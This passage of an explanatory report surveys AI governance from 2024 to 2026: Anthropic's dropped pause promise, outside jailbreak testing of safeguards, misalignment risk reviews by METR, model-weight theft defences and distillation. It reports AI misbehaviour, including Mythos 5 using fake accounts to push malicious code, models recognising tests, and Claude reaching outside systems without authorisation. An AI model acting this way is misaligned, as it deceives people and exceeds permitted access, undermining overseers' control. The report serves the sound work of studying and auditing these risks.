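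The example fits part of the history of testing. OpenAI had few close rivals when it spent six months testing GPT-4, so *s* was small. By the time of o3, it was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to the Financial Times's sources. Better automation also explains some of the fall in testing time, but we can't tell from the published figures how much was due to automation and how much to competition.

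The example also suggests when a clause like OpenAI's could help. Suppose each company promises to wait unless the other launches first. If A breaks the agreement, it gains extra customers only until B responds. If B can respond before A gains $10 million of business, A makes more by waiting. If B takes a month to respond, A will break the agreement. A third company that ignores the agreement, or that a law does not cover, brings back the original problem for both A and B.

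Anthropic says it cares about more than profit, which complicates its argument. If A counted harm to other people as fully as its own losses, it should wait even while B goes ahead, because waiting alone would cost it $50 million and prevent $100 million of harm. Anthropic's argument therefore also has to assume that the business and influence A loses to B would make the world less safe, by enough to outweigh the harm A prevents. Its defenders and critics disagree mainly about this assumption.

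### The arguments over Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options when it could not make a model safe enough. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to a danger others had already created. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused.

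They also value the new reports, which explain Anthropic's decisions to go ahead and cover models it uses internally if those pose significant extra risks. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a serious effort to match any rival whose protections work better at a similar cost. In the example, this is an offer to wait if B waits. The promise could help if rivals believe it and can check that Anthropic keeps it.

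Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, such a release would have been embarrassing, and perhaps dangerous for the company, because it would have invited public scrutiny and government action. A pause would also have shown the public that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Admitting to a high risk in a report and then defending the release would attract much less attention.

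The example shows roughly when such a signal would pay off. Waiting alone costs A $30 million in profit, and a law binding both companies would earn it $10 million on each later launch. If a pause were certain to produce the law, A would recover its loss after three launches. If the chance were one in ten, A would need thirty launches to break even on average. On profit alone, a pause is therefore hard to justify unless governments are already close to acting, and Anthropic thought they weren't. It is much easier to justify if the company also counts the harm to others.

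Williams and Freund also turn Anthropic's reasoning back on it. If only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, at little cost to its position against rivals. And it still largely marks its own work, since it sets the goals and judges its progress, and outside review of the risk reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. (METR did review part of one report in October 2026.)

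A statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 18 November 2026 was harsher, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

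The charge of racing challenges a premise of Anthropic's argument, that a careful company near the front leads the others to improve. As evidence for that premise, Anthropic can point to the safety plans and weapons filters that other companies adopted after it did. But companies can also copy a weakened commitment. Williams and Freund fear that others will treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own promises without publishing more in exchange. A strong competitor, however careful, also gives its rivals another reason to hurry. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and they may have signed for different reasons, so their number is poor evidence on whether a pause by Anthropic would have slowed anyone else.

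## Outside testing of models and their safeguards (2024 to 2026)

A company testing its own model just before launch has reasons to be lenient. Outside testers have no launch to protect, but they usually see only what the company chooses to show them. They try to find out what the model can do without safeguards, and how hard it is to get past the safeguards in the version customers use.

### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

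Testers measuring a model's abilities want its safeguards off, because a refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether the model could write one. Developers therefore give testers a version with the filters disabled, and sometimes one that was never trained to refuse. This is standard in cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

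*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts tests by how much access the tester has to the model. In a black-box test, the tester sends questions and reads answers, much as a customer would. In a white-box test, the tester can also examine the model's internal workings. Gray-box tests fall in between. A multiple-choice exam in virology needs only black-box access. Drawing out everything a model can do requires more access, for example to attach specialised tools or give the model extra training. Testers also benefit from knowing what the developer has already found, since they may otherwise spend their limited time rediscovering it.

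A test of safeguards needs the model as customers will get it, with every filter running. Testers work faster if they also have access that customers lack, such as an account that the developer won't close for suspicious requests, or a record of which filter blocked each request. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, model versions with some protections removed and let the institute read the reasoning of OpenAI's automated safety monitors.

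Testers usually measure a model's safeguards by how long skilled people take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around its safety rules. They look for a method that keeps working because someone building a weapon needs help with many steps, so a single answer is of limited use.

Judging the risk from a model requires testing both its capabilities and its safeguards. A model that knows little about weapons is fairly harmless even without filters, while a filter that an expert can defeat in ten minutes adds little protection if the model could really help someone build a weapon.

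### Layers against weapons misuse

Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons are an example of the safeguards that outside testers try to get past. The company trains the model to refuse and runs classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for weapons-related content and can stop an answer partway through. It also bans some suspicious accounts and lets vetted researchers apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

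An attacker has to get past all of these safeguards at once. If one harmful request in ten gets past the model's training and one in twenty gets past the classifiers, then one in 200 gets past both, provided the failures are unrelated. They may well be related, because a phrasing strange enough to get past the model's training can also get past a classifier built from a similar model. Testers can find out only by testing the layers together.

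Anthropic published test results for its classifiers in early 2025. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for an early version, but it refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing to run. A revised version stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer them by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the revised version, four people got through all eight stages within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

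In January 2026 the company reported a cheaper design, which wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to computing costs. A service handling ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about 5,000 of them instead of 38,000. Most people never ask about pathogens, so these averages understate how often the filters affect people who do, such as microbiologists.

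Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the biological filters among the choices that have cost the company most. In a reply reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he justified the filters by citing worrying results from trials that measured how much the models help people with biology. He added that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

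A strong filter can still fail because the company has not switched it on everywhere, and experts can spend weeks attacking the filter without discovering this. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company took a less favourable view, in retrospect, of the risk from already known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated that risk low.

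### How the British and American institutes got access

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models, before the government had an institute to test them. But in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the new institute test models before release. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch that summer, and the British institute shared its results with the American institute under an agreement the two governments had signed in April.

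In August 2024 the American institute, now called CAISI, reached its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. The American institute found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had judged the model too weak to need the stricter protections of the company's level 3, and released it.

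The clearest examples of outside testing changing a product come from 2025. UK AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of the system, because a patch would have left similar weaknesses open. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and OpenAI made engineering fixes and trained its classifiers further in response. CAISI found two flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

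All of these examples are repairs, and neither institute could block a release. The companies chose which examples to publish, so it is hard to know how typical they are. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains.

CAISI needs no agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models it compared. (CAISI's part in American releases has grown since mid-2026, and the US government has asked to test models before Britain does.)

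AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, issued in December 2025, compares the safeguards of two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. It also says that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied from company to company.

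A safeguard that takes the institute seven hours to break is a serious obstacle to someone without its skills, and the attempts give the developer a chance to notice the account and close it. But once an expert has found a jailbreak, someone else can copy it in minutes. The comparison also covers only one kind of misuse, on which developers had concentrated, so it doesn't show that filters against hacking or fraud improved at the same rate.

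Models' abilities were rising too. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and in 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. Making safeguards forty times stronger is good news, but how good depends on how much more capable the models have become in the meantime. Nobody has combined the two trends into one measure of danger.

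### What a test under a deadline can show

The research nonprofit METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shortly before its release in June 2026. To get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and it did too well overall for the tasks to establish a limit. METR (2026) still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR said it would have needed more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

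If a model breaks into a hardened system during a short test, it has that ability, and a longer test would not change that conclusion. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because tests easily underestimate models.

Failed attacks on a filter give only limited reassurance. If testers make 300 varied attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that attempts of the same kind succeed less than 1% of the time, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 such attempts might still succeed up to ten times. The calculation also leaves out approaches the testers didn't think of, which should worry a developer most.

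Measurements of expert time have the same problem. A team that finds no universal jailbreak in five hours can report only that finding one takes more than five hours. In the British comparison, the stronger of the two models took more than seven hours, so a team with a single afternoon would not have found a universal jailbreak.

More time would not solve every problem, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models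 recognising the test. If the newer models did recognise it, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do outside a test.

The incident also exposed a hazard of testing. Testers remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so a setup mistake can give an unguarded model access to real systems. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

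Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which occurred in January and went undetected until August, when the company found it in transcripts it was assembling for METR, an outside group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts drawn more widely, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and reported finding no other cases as serious.

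Some evidence about a model's safety is available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR has since argued for assessing a whole company at regular intervals. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it called this "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than examining one model at launch. A periodic assessment can also cover models that the company uses only internally. It cannot replace a check before release if the danger is misuse, since a jailbreak can do damage in the first week.

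### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic introduced regular risk reports when it dropped its promise to pause, and these gave METR something to assess in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument is roughly as follows. The models probably have no strong abilities that they are hiding. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, monitoring and other barriers will probably prevent a catastrophe.

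The last defence is weaker against a model that is misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing. Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe in that case, so it relies heavily on its claim that no such model exists. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

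Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

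So if a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, the next model needs a new safety argument. The criticism is credible partly because Anthropic could have suppressed it and didn't. The agreement that risk was low deserves less weight, because Jurkovic and colleagues could check the company's reasoning but couldn't independently verify the facts behind it.

METR had earlier criticized Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

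In October Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and its evaluators' understanding. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

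The first results came on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A light reading of a document would probably not have produced that finding, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is the kind of judgement that companies have most reason to make in their own favour.

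Readers cannot fully check it, though. METR reported in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them. When evaluators get deeper access, more of their evidence is likely to be secret, so the public has to rely more on their reputation.

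In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, objects to this reliance, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. AI evaluators don't yet have agreed rules like those that let accountants audit a company's books, and other researchers can't help develop them without published evidence.

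### Public or private testers

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems from older industries for guidance on auditing AI. Most were American, and they included those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of it where the risks were better understood and there were many products to check, as with radio devices.

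| Who tests | Pressure on their judgement | Staff and money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public scrutiny | Hard to adjust quickly | Security clearances and legal powers |
| Private firm appointed by government | Does good work to win the next appointment | Slowed by public tendering | Depends on clearance |
| Private firm chosen by the developer | May be lenient to win the next contract | Flexible | Depends on clearance |
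| Developer's own staff | The company's interests | Available at once | Full internal access |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or specialists they appoint, carry out the frontier AI tests that bear on national security and need deep access to the model. They say private auditors could run standard black-box tests, review company governance and do most security audits, with the government checking the quality of their work. The case for public testers is strongest in weapons and cyber work, because agencies often can't share the classified data involved.

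The main argument for private testers is that they can hire and reassign specialists faster than a government department, which may have to wait for its budget. Public institutes also have to compete on pay for people who could work at OpenAI. In the figures Stein and colleagues used, a cybersecurity analyst at a nuclear plant earned about $122,000. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness a base salary more than four times that, though the two jobs differ in rank.

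Stein and colleagues estimate that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public staff for auditing if AI stays risky and a few companies dominate it. Up to a dozen of them might work on a single threat. They reached this rough estimate by scaling other regulators' staff numbers to the AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion, a method that turns 40 nuclear cybersecurity auditors into between 1,250 and 2,000. Revenue is a poor measure of how much auditing is needed, since a company can double its sales without training another model.

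The study acknowledges that its comparison with other industries describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Government inspectors are heavily involved in aviation, and flying is very safe, but the study can't show that the inspectors' involvement made it safe. The comparison also assumes that auditors know what to look for, which is mostly true in aviation.

METR doesn't fit neatly into the table. It is a nonprofit that asks for donations, so it has less reason than a commercial auditor to please the companies it examines. But it depends on them for access, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Unlike aviation inspectors, UK AISI and CAISI also needed a company's agreement in this period to test its unreleased models, even though they had security clearances and public backing.

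Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions address financial influence better than control over access, because a developer can still decline to invite a critical evaluator back. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If two teams can run the same test and get the same result, it matters less which of them the developer prefers. Some proposals from 2026 would have governments accredit private verifiers, so that developers would no longer decide who is qualified.

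## Protecting model weights from theft (2024 to 2026)

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The developer can't recall the stolen copy the way it can repair a faulty filter. The thief also gets the results of very expensive work almost free. RAND (2024) cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so a thief with the right computers could have produced a million words for about $7. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

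Criminals might want a model that will write attacks without refusing, or they might threaten to publish a stolen model unless the developer pays. Insiders already have passwords and know where the files are. A foreign government might want a model to help it catch up in AI or to use for hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds the newer worry that the company's own models might break out of its systems or that someone might use an AI model to break in.

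### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from companies, government and the security industry about how someone might steal model weights and how to stop them. It found 38 distinct routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. RAND also described five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

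| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Good passwords and prompt software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Two-step logins, encryption, security training for staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, few people with access, and tools that let staff use the weights without copying them |
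| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | Encryption even while the model is running, physical limits on outgoing data, close checks on staff and suppliers |
| 5 | The same hackers' top-priority operations | Isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, heavily guarded sites |

The weakest attacker in RAND's scheme is one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a group of roughly a thousand experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and the powers of a state.

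These classes may not stay fixed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes misuse of the company's models, concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because AI supplies the skills and tools that only well-funded groups used to have. If that is right, defences designed for criminal syndicates may soon face criminals who can do what RAND expected only of states.

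### Why the top level is hard for a public service

When millions of people use a model, its developer can't keep the weights on computers with no network connection, as a government can with a secret file, because every answer has to travel from the machines that hold the weights to the internet.

Model weights fill terabytes, while an answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a developer can cap outgoing data at a level that still serves customers but makes theft slow. Suppose a service sends ten million 4-kilobyte answers a day, or 40 gigabytes in total, and its weights fill 2 terabytes. If the cap is 40 gigabytes a day, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 50 days to copy the weights, and customers would notice immediately. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need almost 14 years. If both the traffic and the cap were ten times as large, the same thief would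 need about 16 months.

The cap also covers only one of the routes by which weights could be stolen. Others remain because researchers need fast access to the weights to train and study the model, engineers install updates, and a large service keeps copies in many data centres. Anthropic expects securing the weights to get harder as it adds computing from providers whose security varies, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

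Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences, says better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could also slow work on new models. A company that adopts them alone therefore risks falling behind its competitors, much like one that delays a launch alone.

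### What developers promise and what they have reached

In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, which it calls AI safety level 3 (Anthropic's levels and RAND's are different scales). It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for two more dangerous abilities: replacing the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and automating AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach RAND's level 4 alone.

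For models that can automate AI research, the recommendation also covers insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan at that point is to fund "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. The policy adds that companies bound by a credible shared safety regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. This would reduce the security they need, though they would still have to guard against states outside the regime.

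The August risk report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights. Two people must approve access, staff log in with hardware keys, only approved programs can run, and the company limits outgoing data. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version without saying which six they applied to. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish a list of weak points, but readers can't tell how many of the controls have serious gaps.

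Anthropic made its largest known security effort in April 2026, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Staff reduced how many people and programs had standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort is unusually good evidence that a company will give up product work for security. It also means that some fairly basic protections were incomplete when Anthropic already had a model it considered a target for well-resourced attackers.

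On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with security reviews, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

The objection is fair, but the finding fits what Anthropic has published. Its safety level 3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall slightly short of RAND's. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet keep out the attackers its standard excludes.

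Much less is public about OpenAI's defences. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that AI developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expected this to end as companies moved weights into data centres. Inspectors working inside a company would learn much more than Wang and colleagues could from public documents, and they could publish a security level without publishing the weak points.

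### Leaks and break-ins

By 2024, RAND had counted one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models. Meta's language model leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024. People with legitimate access appear to have leaked both, and defenses against outsiders would not have stopped them.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its models. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had reached no weights or customer data. They could use the model through the vendors' system but could not copy its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by cancelling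 the key.

In September three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company is only one step towards stealing its weights, which may sit behind several more barriers, but a team of three is much closer to the bottom of RAND's scale than to the top.

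The public record is not a reliable measure of how many thefts of model weights have happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Do companies need government help?

Anthropic no longer makes a unilateral promise to protect more capable models from foreign states, partly because RAND found that reaching security level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

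The finding rests on expert judgement. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier companies, who might welcome the conclusion that their companies couldn't reach the top security level. But six worked on information security for national security agencies, and the basic reasoning is persuasive, because a company can't see what a foreign intelligence service is planning and can't arrest or retaliate against its attackers.

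However, the finding is about level 5 and doesn't explain why a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be at or below level 3. Level 3 requires centralised copies of the weights, restricted access and a good programme for catching insiders, all of which a company can manage itself. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Her view is compatible with Anthropic's, because companies can get well beyond their present level alone but will probably need help to reach level 5.

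Threat intelligence is the easiest help to give. Agencies can tell companies which groups are trying to steal their weights and how. CSET suggests expanding the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal programme that has run AI security exercises, or setting up a centre where AI companies and agencies would share warnings. Rosen says companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. Some of their staff would need security clearances to read them.

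Governments could also help developers vet staff. An employer can check references and criminal records, but a security service is more likely to find out whether an applicant is in contact with foreign spies. Government agencies also have decades of experience running buildings and networks that hold secrets. They could share their designs for secure facilities or go further and let developers keep the most dangerous models on government sites.

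The last kind of help is research. CSET wants DARPA and IARPA, which fund advanced research for the US military and intelligence agencies, to work on ways for customers to use a model without exposing its weights. If they published the results as open-source designs, every developer could use them, including those too small to have a close relationship with an agency.

The government help that developers are known to have received mostly addresses problems other than weight theft. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2025 that American and British government researchers had helped OpenAI and Anthropic make their models harder to misuse. However, a thief with the weights could run the models without the classifiers that guard against misuse. Anthropic also had a $200 million agreement to develop models for the Defense Department, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up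 with OpenAI for security tests*.

Companies also share information with governments, as Anthropic does when it passes on intelligence about attackers it finds using its models. Agencies may have given companies more help in private, but Rosen was still calling for classified assessments and specialist expertise in December 2026, which suggests that companies did not have enough help.

Government help would not guarantee success either. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, which would probably lead the work of protecting American models.

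### The price of closer ties

An agency that protects a model may also gain power over it. If the weights are on a government site, officials can cut off the developer's access or take a copy. If staff need clearances, officials influence whom the company can hire, which matters in a field that employs many foreign researchers. The agency may also be a customer, as the Defense Department was for Anthropic, and could want a version with fewer restrictions.

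Secrecy makes such power harder to notice. CSET says the public should know who has access to frontier abilities, particularly in hacking and military strategy, because these abilities could help individuals concentrate power. It accepts that a government might want to keep a new ability secret for a while to prepare for it, but thinks there are strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive information.

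One reply is that security requires secrecy about only a few things. A developer can hide the layout of its data centres and still publish its test results, the rules it trains its models to follow and a list of the organisations with special access. CSET also proposes a secure line through which employees could report a company that acts against national security or breaks its own commitments. Employees would also need somewhere else to report, such as a committee of Congress, in case the agency receiving the reports were part of the problem.

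The danger also depends on the kind of help. Warnings about hacking groups give an agency little control over a company, and published research gives it almost none, but vetting and the use of government sites give it much more. It would be sensible to use warnings and published research widely now, and to settle who may use or copy a model before moving any weights onto a government site. Refusing all help is also risky, because a foreign state might then steal the weights.

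### Copying without theft

A rival can learn a great deal from a developer without obtaining the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and design knowledge that make models better, and lists 44 ways to steal them. People can pass on some of these ideas in a short conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen, so limiting outgoing data does not protect them. Developers may also hold other dangerous secrets. According to Faisal, the National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the codes that protect sensitive data.

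The main dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Records of how the stronger model worked through a task are especially valuable because they show the method as well as the result. The copy is imperfect and lacks the original developer's filters and monitoring.

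In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies based in China of industrial-scale distillation attacks. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, so the technique's common use doesn't settle whether these companies had permission to distill these models.

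It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. If most of their progress comes from their own research, even a perfect defence against distillation would do little to slow it.

Anthropic has tested its own defences by training models on real transcripts. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. To make the transcripts less useful, it shows customers only summaries of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model rewrite much of the text between the steps of a task. These defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the August report, the full set covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

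A developer can also look for suspicious accounts, but a company collecting transcripts can easily spread its requests across many accounts. To get 10,000 transcripts, it could open 200 accounts and collect 50 from each, which looks like ordinary use. It could also take 2,500 from each of four American developers, so that none of them would see enough to count as a successful attack by Anthropic's measure. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would burden honest customers somewhat, and a foreign company could still buy access through someone else.

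A government can combine reports from all four developers and trace the companies behind the accounts. It can also impose sanctions or raise the matter in talks with Beijing, which no developer can do effectively. But it doesn't run the models, so it can't spot an unusual pattern of questions or block an answer. It depends on developers to report what they see, and rivals may be reluctant to share that information with one another.

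Success against distillation could make theft more likely. Anthropic expects its weights to become a more attractive target as it closes other routes to its models' capabilities. A developer that tightens identity checks and hides its models' reasoning therefore needs to protect its weights better at the same time.

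## Monitoring use and reporting danger to the authorities (2025 to 2026)

The account checks that catch distillers are one part of monitoring. Software flags conversations that look like misuse, reviewers read them, and the company can then restrict or close the account. Finally, the company decides whether to tell anyone else, such as another developer, the intended victim, the police or an intelligence agency.

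Mistakes do more harm at each step. A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a wrong ban loses the company a customer, but a wrong report can send police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. A company can therefore have good grounds to ban a user without enough evidence to report them.

### Why most alarms are false

Very few users plan serious violence, so even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a given week and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that flags 90% of those planning an attack and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

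In general, let *p* be the share of users who are dangerous, *t* the share of dangerous users the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

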